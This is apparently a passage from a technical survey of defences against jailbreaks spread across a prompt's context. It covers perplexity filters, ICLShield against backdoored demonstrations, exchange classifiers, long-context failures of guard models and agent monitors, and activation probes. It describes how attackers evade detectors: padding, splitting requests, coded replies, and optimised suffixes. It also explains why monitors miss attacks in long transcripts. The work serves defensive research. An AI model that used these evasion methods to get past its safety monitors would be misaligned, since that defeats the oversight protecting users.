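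A newer comparison by Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *LongGuard*, found that a perplexity filter had a small effect. They used the filter as a baseline for a defence that changes the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 63.5% to 56.5% on HarmBench and from 74.8% to 67.0% on AdvBench. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the rate from 39.5% to 35.5% on HarmBench and from 43.5% to 39.0% on AdvBench.

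The filter may not have been reacting to the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also tested three other attacks, two of which build up to a harmful request over several turns instead of listing examples. Across both models and both sets of requests, the filter removed about 10 to 12% of each attack's successes. If it had detected something specific to many-shot prompts, its effect should have varied more between attacks. Perhaps it blocked some unusually worded requests that all four attacks shared, though the paper doesn't examine this.

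The number of examples behind these figures is also uncertain. In its main results, the paper labels them 32-shot attacks, but a later test gives 63.5% for Llama at 64 shots, and Qwen reaches 39.5% only at 256. The comparison with and without the filter may still be fair, but we can't tell from these figures how well the filter works for a particular number of examples.

A high-perplexity filter is unsuited to the loan files because it flags improbable text, and a model that has picked up the rule assigns each new decision a higher probability. Suppose the probability of the word "declined" starts at 50% and rises to 95% in later Northgate files. Its surprisal, the negative natural log of that probability, then falls from 0.69 to 0.05. In a file of 100 tokens, this changes the average surprisal per token by less than 0.01, which is far too little to notice.

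A defender could look at the decision words alone and check whether they become easier to predict as the prompt goes on. This check would cover more than one example at a time, because the model's predictions depend on all the earlier files. It might reveal that the decisions follow some rule. But an honest prompt that teaches the model to decline applicants with high debts would also make the decisions easier to predict, so the defender would still have to work out what the rule is.

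### Poisoned demonstrations

A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. An attacker can do this through a shared prompt template that mixes ordinary demonstrations with some that contain the trigger and the attacker's preferred answer. When the task is judging film reviews, for example, the link between phrase and answer may become visible only across several examples. These attacks are therefore among the closest tested analogues of a jointly specified task.

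Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, tested a token-level filter called ONION against these attacks. ONION deletes words that make a text much more surprising, in the hope that one of them is the trigger. On average, it lowered attack success by only 3.47 percentage points. Translating the text into another language and back, which might destroy a trigger phrase, lowered it by an average of 3.06 points. Results varied widely. On the small model GPT-NEO-1.3B, ONION cut the attack's success on news classification from 94.8% to 46.5%, but on film reviews the success rate rose from 92.2% to 98.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a filter that looks for odd words is poorly suited to catching a natural phrase.

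Their own defence, ICLShield, does not filter anything. It leaves the suspicious demonstrations in the prompt and adds clean ones from a dataset that the defender trusts. The reasoning is Bayesian, like the formula for harmful and safe assistants. Ren and colleagues assume that the model learns both the intended task and the backdoor from the poisoned set, and they derive the limit

attack success ≤ 1 / (1 + R),

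where R is the probability of the intended task divided by the probability of the backdoor, given the demonstrations. Each clean example multiplies R by some factor. If the two tasks start level, the limit is 50%. If each clean example then favours the intended task by a factor of 1.5, six of them raise R to about 11 and lower the limit to about 8%.

ICLShield gives each candidate from the clean dataset two scores and takes half of its additions from the top of each ranking:

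- **Similarity** measures how close the candidate's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, is to that of the poisoned demonstrations. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but the poisoned set contains it, so similar candidates should be more likely to resemble it.
- **Confidence** is the probability that the model gives to the candidate's correct answer after reading the poisoned demonstrations. A high value means that the candidate fits the intended task as the model currently understands it.

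ICLShield lowered attack success by 29.14 percentage points on average. On GPT-NEO-1.3B with film reviews, adding six examples reduced it from 92.2% to 36.0%. Most of the reduction seems to come from adding clean examples of any kind, since randomly chosen ones were apparently only about 9 points worse. With GPT-4o, the success rate on news classification fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, although the attack was already weak.

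The defence has clear limits. One attack plants an extra reasoning step in maths problems, and ICLShield only reduced how often Llama-3-8B reproduced that step from 98% to 64%. On OPT-66B, the largest open model in the test, attack success on film reviews fell from 100% to 76%, while accuracy on clean reviews dropped from 88% to 69%. The four GPT-style models lost an average of 12 points of clean accuracy on news classification, so a defender would be accepting frequent mistakes on ordinary inputs to reduce a rare attack.

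The confidence score could also backfire on the loan prompt. ICLShield measures confidence with the suspicious demonstrations still in the prompt. If the model has learned to decline Northgate applicants, it will be most confident about fair decisions that happen to agree with that rule, such as a justified decline in Northgate. These do the least to correct the bias. The score makes more sense for a backdoor, because clean inputs lack the trigger and the model still handles them normally. For the loan rule, approved applicants from Northgate would be better examples, but the defender would need to know the rule to choose them.

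### Do formal limits on filtering apply?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that some limits on filters remain however good the classifier is. They describe a "mosaic prompt", in which a user splits a forbidden text into permissible parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and then joins them. One of their examples is a malicious program whose functions are each harmless. The filter fails because it checks each part without access to the others or to the user's plan for joining them.

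The argument applies to a filter that reads loan files one at a time, but not to one that reads the whole prompt, because all 20 files arrive together. Glukhov and colleagues' attack depends on separate conversations to keep the defender from seeing every part at once.

Their attack also requires the user to know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can make the attack pointless. For example, someone who asks a model for single letters and assembles a forbidden text from them must already know the text. The loan prompt does not have this weakness because the model combines the parts. A bank employee who pastes in the files may not even know that they contain a rule.

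Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input. It also matters little for the loan files, because a count over the 20 decisions is enough to check whether they follow a given rule.

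Ball and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to filters that check whole prompts. They show that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their construction hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and uses a specially designed model whose behaviour they describe as contrived. Further versions of the result cover slower filters but require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

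A filter that reads one loan file at a time fails even with unlimited computing power, because no single file contains the evidence. A short script could find the split in a fraction of a second if it had all 20 files and was written to compare decisions by district.

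## What does a detector gain by reading the whole context?

A detector that reads the whole prompt can add up weak signs of harm from many demonstrations and compare the demonstrations with each other. Adding up weak signs is enough to detect the slightly misleading sales emails, but finding the rule in the loan files requires comparison. Several such detectors exist, and the best-tested one also judges the model's reply. However, most guard models get worse as prompts get longer, and apparently nobody has tested a detector on demonstrations that specify a harmful task only when taken together.

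### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a classifier gives each demonstration a suspicion score. Harmless demonstrations score 0 on average and attack demonstrations score 0.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a single score is weak evidence either way. Assume also that the scores are independent and that the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

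The defender could flag a prompt if any one score is very high. With 100 demonstrations, the cut-off must be about 3.7 to keep false alarms at 1%, and only about 1 in 1,500 attack demonstrations exceeds that. The defender could instead add the scores. The total for a harmless prompt averages 0 with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so a cut-off of about 23 gives the same false-alarm rate. The total for an attack averages 50 and almost always exceeds this cut-off.

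| Demonstrations | Attacks caught by flagging any high score | Attacks caught by flagging a high total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 46% |
| 100 | 6% | over 99% |

The total works better in long prompts because the signal grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, n, while the noise grows only with √n. Four demonstrations provide too little evidence for either method.

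Real scores are rarely independent, because the demonstrations in a prompt usually share an author, a subject and a style. A harmless prompt about drug interactions, for example, might score slightly high on every demonstration because of its subject. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With 100 demonstrations, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 33. A defender who keeps the old cut-off would then flag 24% of harmless prompts. Raising the cut-off to get back to 1% lowers the detection rate from over 99% to 21%, and even an unlimited number of demonstrations would raise it only to about 23%.

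Harmless padding also weakens a detector that simply adds up the demonstrations' scores. If an attacker puts 900 harmless demonstrations before the 100 harmful ones, this detector catches only about 23% of attacks, even when the scores are independent.

*SafeDream* (2026), a detector for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, uses a running total that copes better with padding:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

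Here Λₜ is the risk score of turn t, converted to log-odds, and κ is the average Λₜ in harmless conversations. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. Since G can't fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long innocent opening to offset later risky turns. But this floor also keeps random ups and downs from canceling out, so if only the harmless average is subtracted, G tends to rise even in harmless conversations. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, G averages about 7 after 100 harmless turns and about 25 after 1,000. A threshold suited to short chats would therefore cause many false alarms on long ones.

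*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that a weighted average of the scores can never exceed the highest single score, so averaging hides persistence. Its formula instead adds together the highest risk and measures of how persistent the risk is and how many categories of risk appear. This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the defender would get about 130 false alarms for every attack caught.

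None of these totals would reveal the loan rule unless the defender already suspected a particular district, because the files score the same on average as a fair bank's.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's older safeguard used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. An attacker could get past the first by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through the prompt, and past the second by having the model answer in a code defined only in the prompt. The prompt and the reply each looked harmless when checked without the other.

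Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised replies. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers still considered the weakness serious, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

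Cunningham and colleagues' replacement is an exchange classifier, for which they used their existing input classifier without extra training. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes its reply, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. If the model puts the scattered pieces back together in its reply, the classifier can recognise the result and stop the reply partway. It can also use the prompt to make sense of coded language. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each batch.

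The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to the stronger classifier instead of being blocked, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms. It passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, which passes on about 5.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version uses, in total, roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run the model.

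The table shows how the four systems did when outsiders tried to break them for rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
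| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The drop in refusals is smaller than Anthropic advertises. Anthropic measures it from 0.38%, the rate for the first published version, but the rebuilt older system in the table refused only 0.073%.

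### How strong is the red-teaming evidence?

Anthropic writes that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, but the counts are weak evidence that it is more robust. The observed rate of serious failures fell by 53%, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million attempts, and the new rate is based on only two failures in 226,000 attempts. At the old rate, that many attempts would have produced about 4.2 failures on average, and chance alone would give two or fewer about 21% of the time, or about 25% after allowing for uncertainty in the old rate.

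The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no more robust than the older one, a gap this large in their favour would occur about 4 or 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a person who finds one successful attack can often adapt it into another. The later rounds also used different rewards and replaced four of the eight questions.

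Some of the improvement could come from using a larger model rather than from reading the prompt and reply together, because the older system checked replies with a smaller one. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

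They also report that four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. This also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break, but it's a single attack. Nobody in the reward programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer every question in detail, although experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

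These results provide little evidence about many-shot prompts in particular. The attackers could choose any method, and the paper doesn't report how many attacks relied on demonstrations. A separate comparison of classifiers on stored attacks cut off every exchange at 20,000 tokens, while Anthropic's own many-shot prompts had been as long as nearly 70,000.

### A detector that decides when to add harmless examples

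Zhang and colleagues' defence for models that take images and text uses a detector to score each input from 0 to 1. The defence lets low-scoring inputs through and refuses high-scoring ones. For scores in between, it adds five harmless demonstrations before the final request. A small network learns the two cut-offs by balancing correct answers to harmless questions against safe replies to harmful ones.

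The detector builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 520 harmful questions written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless ones from a public set of questions about photographs. With a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. That would be 24,000 flags per million harmless inputs, compared with about 500 for Anthropic's final system, although the two teams used very different inputs.

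On Qwen3-VL-8B, the full defence lowered the success rate of image attacks from 57.7% to 25.6%, while the model's average score on ordinary tasks fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. The detector let just 0.3% of the harmful inputs through untouched, so nearly all the successful attacks came from the middle band, where the detector had flagged a risk but the five added examples didn't prevent a harmful answer. Refusing everything in that band would have stopped almost all of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many harmless inputs fell into the band, so we can't tell how many honest users this rule would block.

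Attackers who also optimised their inputs to lower the detector's score raised the success rate from 25.6% to 46.8%. A hardened detector reduced it to 40.8%, about midway between the original 25.6% and the undefended rate.

This detector probably doesn't read the whole context in any useful sense. In the theory, its score depends on the demonstrations as well as the final request, but it was trained on single questions. CLIP's standard text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, too few for eight questions with answers. Unless Zhang and colleagues changed the encoder or combined several scores, the detector probably responds to signs of harm in one part of the input.

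### Long inputs

Most guard models do worse on long prompts, even though a longer prompt should give a whole-context detector more evidence. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested six guardrails on whole many-shot prompts. On average, the guardrails caught 93.3% of prompts of about 4,000 words but only 39.4% of the longest, which ran to 58,000 words. Two of the six, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, caught nearly every prompt at every length. The other four must have caught only about one in ten of the longest prompts on average, even though every demonstration in them was openly harmful.

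Chen and colleagues found that guardrails miss short unsafe passages in long harmless texts partly because those passages receive too little attention. At the token where a guardrail forms its verdict, the unsafe passage received three to five times less attention in texts of 32,000 words than in texts of about 250. When they hid everything except the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Attention lost to harmless text can't fully explain the failures on many-shot prompts, because those prompts contain hardly any harmless text.

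Tests on short texts don't show which detectors will work on long ones. As the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's detection rate fell from 83.7% to 68.9%, while WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) similarly found that two of seven monitors were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and that nothing in the short-session results predicted the drop.

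Larger models have the same weakness. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. Detection was worst in the middle of a transcript. For a model that didn't reason before answering, detection fell to 5% with 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it. Regular reminders to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Each attack occupied a short section of the transcript, and attacks spread over the whole context could be even harder to detect, according to the study.

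Long inputs can also cause false suspicion. According to *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't fix this, because the monitor would flag more harmless transcripts than malicious ones.

### Cutting the prompt into windows

Checking a long prompt in short windows solves part of this problem, but each added window is another chance for a false alarm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, guardrails flagged 14% of harmless texts of about 250 words when each text was checked whole. When harmless texts of 32,000 words were checked in windows, the guardrails flagged 35% of them with 512-word windows and 75% with 64-word windows. Few services could block harmless users that often. The rates are high partly because many of the harmless passages came from safety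 benchmarks and could easily look suspicious.

Splitting the context into windows can also hide the pattern that a detector needs to find. Suppose the loan prompt lists the ten Northgate files first and then the ten Riverside files, and a detector reads ten files at a time. The first window contains only declined applicants, which could mean that the bank is strict, and the second contains only approved applicants, which could mean that it is generous. Neither window has files from both districts, so the detector can't compare the two.

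The defender can still compare files in different windows by passing a summary from one window to the next. For the loan files, the summary would need only the number of approvals and rejections in each district, four numbers in all. But the defender would have to know in advance that district matters, or have the detector record every attribute in every file. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a two-stage method called ledger-based monitoring. A similar method would suit the loan prompt, with one stage extracting each applicant's details and decision and another comparing them.

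### Patterns spread over separate requests

An attacker can also divide a harmful task among separate requests, as in Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic prompts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who send each part under a new identity. The paper tests ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests that call for the same capabilities. No defence stopped the attacks while denying at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed attack without retries, the best possible result depends on how harmless requests are grouped. A defender can do well if honest users have lasting, recognisable identities, but not if their requests look as unconnected as the attacker's.

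This is less of a problem for attacks that rely on demonstrations, because the model can compare loan files only if they are in the same context, and a detector can read that context too. The exception is an application that carries text over from earlier conversations, because the detector must then read the stored text too.

### False alarms on honest prompts with many examples

A company that moderates an online forum might give a model 100 abusive posts, each labeled "remove", and ask it to label the next one. If the posts average 0.5 on the suspicion scale, they total 50, the same as the attack in the worked example. A detector that relies on the total would therefore raise a false alarm, and adding more posts would make that more certain.

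A moderation set differs from a many-shot jailbreak in the assistant's replies, which label abuse instead of complying with harmful requests. A detector should therefore score each request together with its reply. An exchange classifier does this and can also check whether the model's new reply is merely a label, so it suits customers with such prompts better than a total based on the users' messages alone.

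Some rules are much cruder. *Peak + Accumulation* describes an earlier detector that counts more than three question-and-answer pairs in a prompt as one of several warning signs. Almost every ordinary few-shot prompt would trigger this sign, including one that teaches a model to sort film reviews, so it is almost no evidence of harm. The detector doesn't necessarily block every such prompt, because it combines this sign with others.

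A low overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a moderation dataset and a detector blocked every one, its false-positive rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.06%, even though the forum company would find the model useless. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then measured refusals on real traffic. Neither figure shows how the system treats prompts with hundreds of examples. A fair test would report results for such prompts separately and include moderation data, medical records and translations.

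### Has any detector faced a jointly specified task?

No published test seems to use demonstrations that look harmless individually and reveal a harmful rule only when compared. The closest tests use harmful requests split into parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes sequences in which parts of a harmful task alternate with unrelated harmless requests. It counts a set of messages as harmful if together they entail a harmful intent.

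The loan files wouldn't meet that definition. Twenty decisions don't entail the rule "decline Northgate", since a fair officer could in principle have made all of them. They only make the rule a much more likely explanation than chance. A detector that pieces together a divided request could therefore do well on this benchmark and still miss the rule.

A detector that uses context doesn't necessarily look for joint patterns, either. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) criticises earlier detectors for judging sentences in isolation. Its own detector uses the user's question and the surrounding document, but it still labels each sentence as malicious or harmless. The researchers trained it on documents into which they had inserted malicious sentences, and the loan prompt contains no such sentence.

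Sometimes even the whole context isn't enough. In one test, *The Oversight Gap* built transcripts so that one alone carried no information about whether it was harmful. Monitors that received one transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns, which is no better than guessing. The loan prompt could have the same problem if the bank had a good reason that the files leave out, such as the flood plain.

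A defender could also check what the model does with the files instead of searching them for a rule. The defender would run the prompt, then change only the 21st applicant's district from Northgate to Riverside and run it again. If the decision consistently changes from "declined" to "approved" over several runs, the model is using the district. This works even if every file looks harmless, but it requires extra runs for each attribute checked. The defender would still need to choose the attributes and find out whether the bank had a legitimate reason to treat the districts differently.

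## Can a model's activations reveal or stop an attack spread across the context?

A detector that reads only text has to infer what a set of demonstrations has in common. The model that receives the prompt may already have inferred this, and its activations may hold the result. Reading them with a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes them anyway. The best probes now find a harmful request buried in nearly a million tokens of harmless code, but researchers have hardly tested them on demonstrations. Editing the activations has worked against several other jailbreaks, but it failed in the one direct test against many-shot prompts.

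### Turning thousands of token scores into one

A linear probe scores each token by a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation. A long prompt therefore produces thousands of scores, and the defender needs a single decision. If sⱼ is the score of token j and n is the number of tokens, there are three common ways to combine them:

- **Mean:** (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- **Maximum:** the largest sⱼ
- **Attention-weighted:** Σ aⱼsⱼ, where the probe learns which tokens deserve a larger weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1

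Suppose a prompt has 20,000 tokens. Harmless tokens score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1 because their subjects and styles differ. In one attack, 200 tokens score 4 on average and the rest look harmless, so the prompt's average rises by only 0.04. In another attack, every token scores 0.5 higher than usual. The table shows how many attacks each rule would catch if the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

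| Rule | 200 tokens score 4 | Every token scores 0.5 higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3% | over 99% |
| Maximum | nearly 100% | 11% |

The maximum score doesn't reliably reveal the small shift because the highest of 20,000 harmless scores is already around 4, and an increase of 0.5 is within its normal variation.

Attention weighting is a compromise, but it can also fail on long inputs. Suppose the probe gives each of the 200 suspicious tokens ten times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 1,000-token prompt, those 200 tokens receive 71% of the total weight, and the final score is about 2.9. In a 20,000-token prompt, they receive 9%, and the score drops to 0.37. In a million-token prompt, the score is less than 0.01.

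What a probe can find depends on the model as well as on these rules. If the model has combined evidence from many demonstrations at one token, the maximum can detect it there.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, and tested them on much longer inputs. The long attacks averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted of code with one harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

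They proposed two main designs. MultiMax scores each token in several ways, finds the highest score any token gets on each measure, and adds these maxima. The other design, which they selected for further work, computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm, while a short harmful passage still produces a high score.

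| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
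| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Selected ten-token design | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Taking the mean score fails on long inputs, as expected from the arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues write that attention-weighted probes raise too many false alarms on long contexts, but in their results such a probe raised none and missed most of the attacks. Taking the maximum does cause too many false alarms. A version of MultiMax with 20 sets of scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, probably because a million tokens give so many chances for a stray high score.

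Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The ten-token design performed about as well on long inputs after training only on short ones.

None of the designs handled conversations that turn harmful gradually well. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26.3% of multi-turn ones, although its training data included such conversations. The only probes that caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks also flagged at least 70% of the harmless security chats. That false-alarm figure is rough because there were probably only 61 such chats, since every rate in its column is a multiple of 1/61.

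The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of the selected probe had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a combined measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. These results don't support their claim that the variant outperforms every language model they tested.

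The two can be combined so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model, much like the two-stage version of Anthropic's exchange classifier. Passing on about 8% of inputs produced fewer errors than either detector alone, and one combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, though, and many of the differences could be due to chance.

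Kramár and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking as a key change in inputs that their probes should withstand, but they don't list harmful demonstrations among their nine test sets. A request hidden in code is close to the case with 200 high-scoring tokens. An ordinary many-shot prompt has harmful text throughout, so even the mean, which missed 99% of the long attacks here, might do well on it. Slightly misleading sales emails would be harder for the ten-token design because no stretch of ten tokens contains much evidence, and the probe depends on the model having collected it somewhere.

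### How a conversation can hide harm from a probe

Context can also cause a probe to classify harmful text as harmless. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves step by step towards a harmful request. They trained probes on the reply tokens of single exchanges, half of which were harmful, in Llama-3-8B and a version of it trained further to resist jailbreaks. On new single exchanges, the probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of tokens correctly.

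They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful attacks and ran it through the model again with different amounts of the preceding conversation. As they restored more of the conversation, the probes tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful, usually with the sharpest drop when they restored the second-to-last exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose again.

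The results were nearly identical when the whole conversation was inside a single user message, so an invented dialogue affected these activations about as much as a real one. This matters for many-shot prompts, which consist of invented dialogue. It also suggests that removing role markers wouldn't restore the probe's accuracy.

The extra training had the same weakness. It greatly changes the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can't continue the text. In earlier tests it had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

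Five hand-written attacks are a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may have responded to some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations, rather than to the model's representation of harmfulness. Either way, a defender's probe can fail on conversations if it was trained on single exchanges. The same probe might do better on an ordinary many-shot prompt, which surrounds the harmful reply with more harmful text, whereas Crescendo surrounds it with innocent text.

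### Typos in one place and typos everywhere

Small disturbances can help test how a probe combines token positions. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts, then added ordinary typos. A typo rotated the activation at its token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens.

They compared messages that had about three mistakes, mostly near the end, with messages that had typos in every second word. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of malicious prompts each probe caught, with false alarms held at 1%.

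| What the probe reads | Mistakes near the end | Typos in every second word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, with a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Combining scores over the whole message nearly removed the damage from typos in one place. A larger classifier at the last token didn't help, so where the probe read activations mattered more than its size. With typos everywhere, the attention-weighted and maximum probes still lost almost 4 points, and the mean over all tokens did worst. The mean is good at detecting a small shift on every token, but it can't distinguish an attack from bad typing. An attacker could exploit this by spreading disturbances through every demonstration.

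David and colleagues also found a fix for the last-token probe that takes little compute. They add about 30 neutral tokens after the message, read the activation at the last one, and discard the added tokens before the model replies. By the last neutral token, the disturbance has mostly faded, and the loss from mistakes near the end of the message shrinks from 12 points to 0.6. A detector for demonstrations could read the activation at the same position, because the model has processed all of them by then.

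Unfamiliar data reduced detection much more than typos did. When the researchers left one of their 29 datasets out of training and tested on it, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4% on familiar data at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The neutral tokens raised that average to only 47.2%. A probe trained without harmful demonstrations may well perform closer to these lower figures than to 97.4%.

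### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can also search for inputs that a particular detector will miss. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, did this against the JBShield detector on Llama-3-8B. JBShield reads the last token of a prompt and computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a known kind of jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker has to lower just one of them. Derya and Sunar's attack, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, whereas JBShield's developers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings.

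JBShield also edits the activations of flagged prompts, strengthening the signal of harmful content and weakening the signal of a jailbreak. The same attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the full system.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the refusal direction. This is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely the activations align with that direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes

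M = min(d₊, d₋),

where d₊ is the distance of those numbers from a cluster of harmless prompts and d₋ is their distance from a cluster of plain harmful requests, both scaled by how much each cluster varies. A high M means that the prompt resembles neither. Plain harmful requests pass because the model should refuse them anyway.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that broke JBShield, meaning a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 99% of the time. It caught all 164 attacks with a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, and 81.1% of them with a 1% rate. A 5% false alarm rate is too high for most services to block flagged prompts outright.

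Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their strongest attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The optimisation nearly always overcame the model's refusal but rarely made the 15 numbers look ordinary at the same time. Because they tested about 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, which is still much better than JBShield's result.

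However, these adaptive attacks used optimised suffixes, not demonstrations. Demonstrations are usually fluent, and RTV was much weaker against fluent text. It caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, where a language model rewrites the request until it works. Chen and colleagues, who developed the one-demonstration defence, found that harmful examples gradually move the request's activation towards the harmless side. If that movement also appears in RTV's 15 numbers, the detector could catch a prompt that has moved partway to the harmless cluster but miss one with enough examples to reach it. It might also flag a harmless prompt with hundreds of examples because it looks unlike the short prompts that define the clusters.

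### What a probe would need to find the loan rule

All these probes learned to recognise harmful subject matter or signs of a jailbreak, and the loan files contain neither. A probe for the loan rule would need training prompts that differ only in the rule. One such pair would be the 20 files with their original decisions and the same files with the decisions reassigned evenly. To tell many such pairs apart, a probe would have to rely on comparisons between files.

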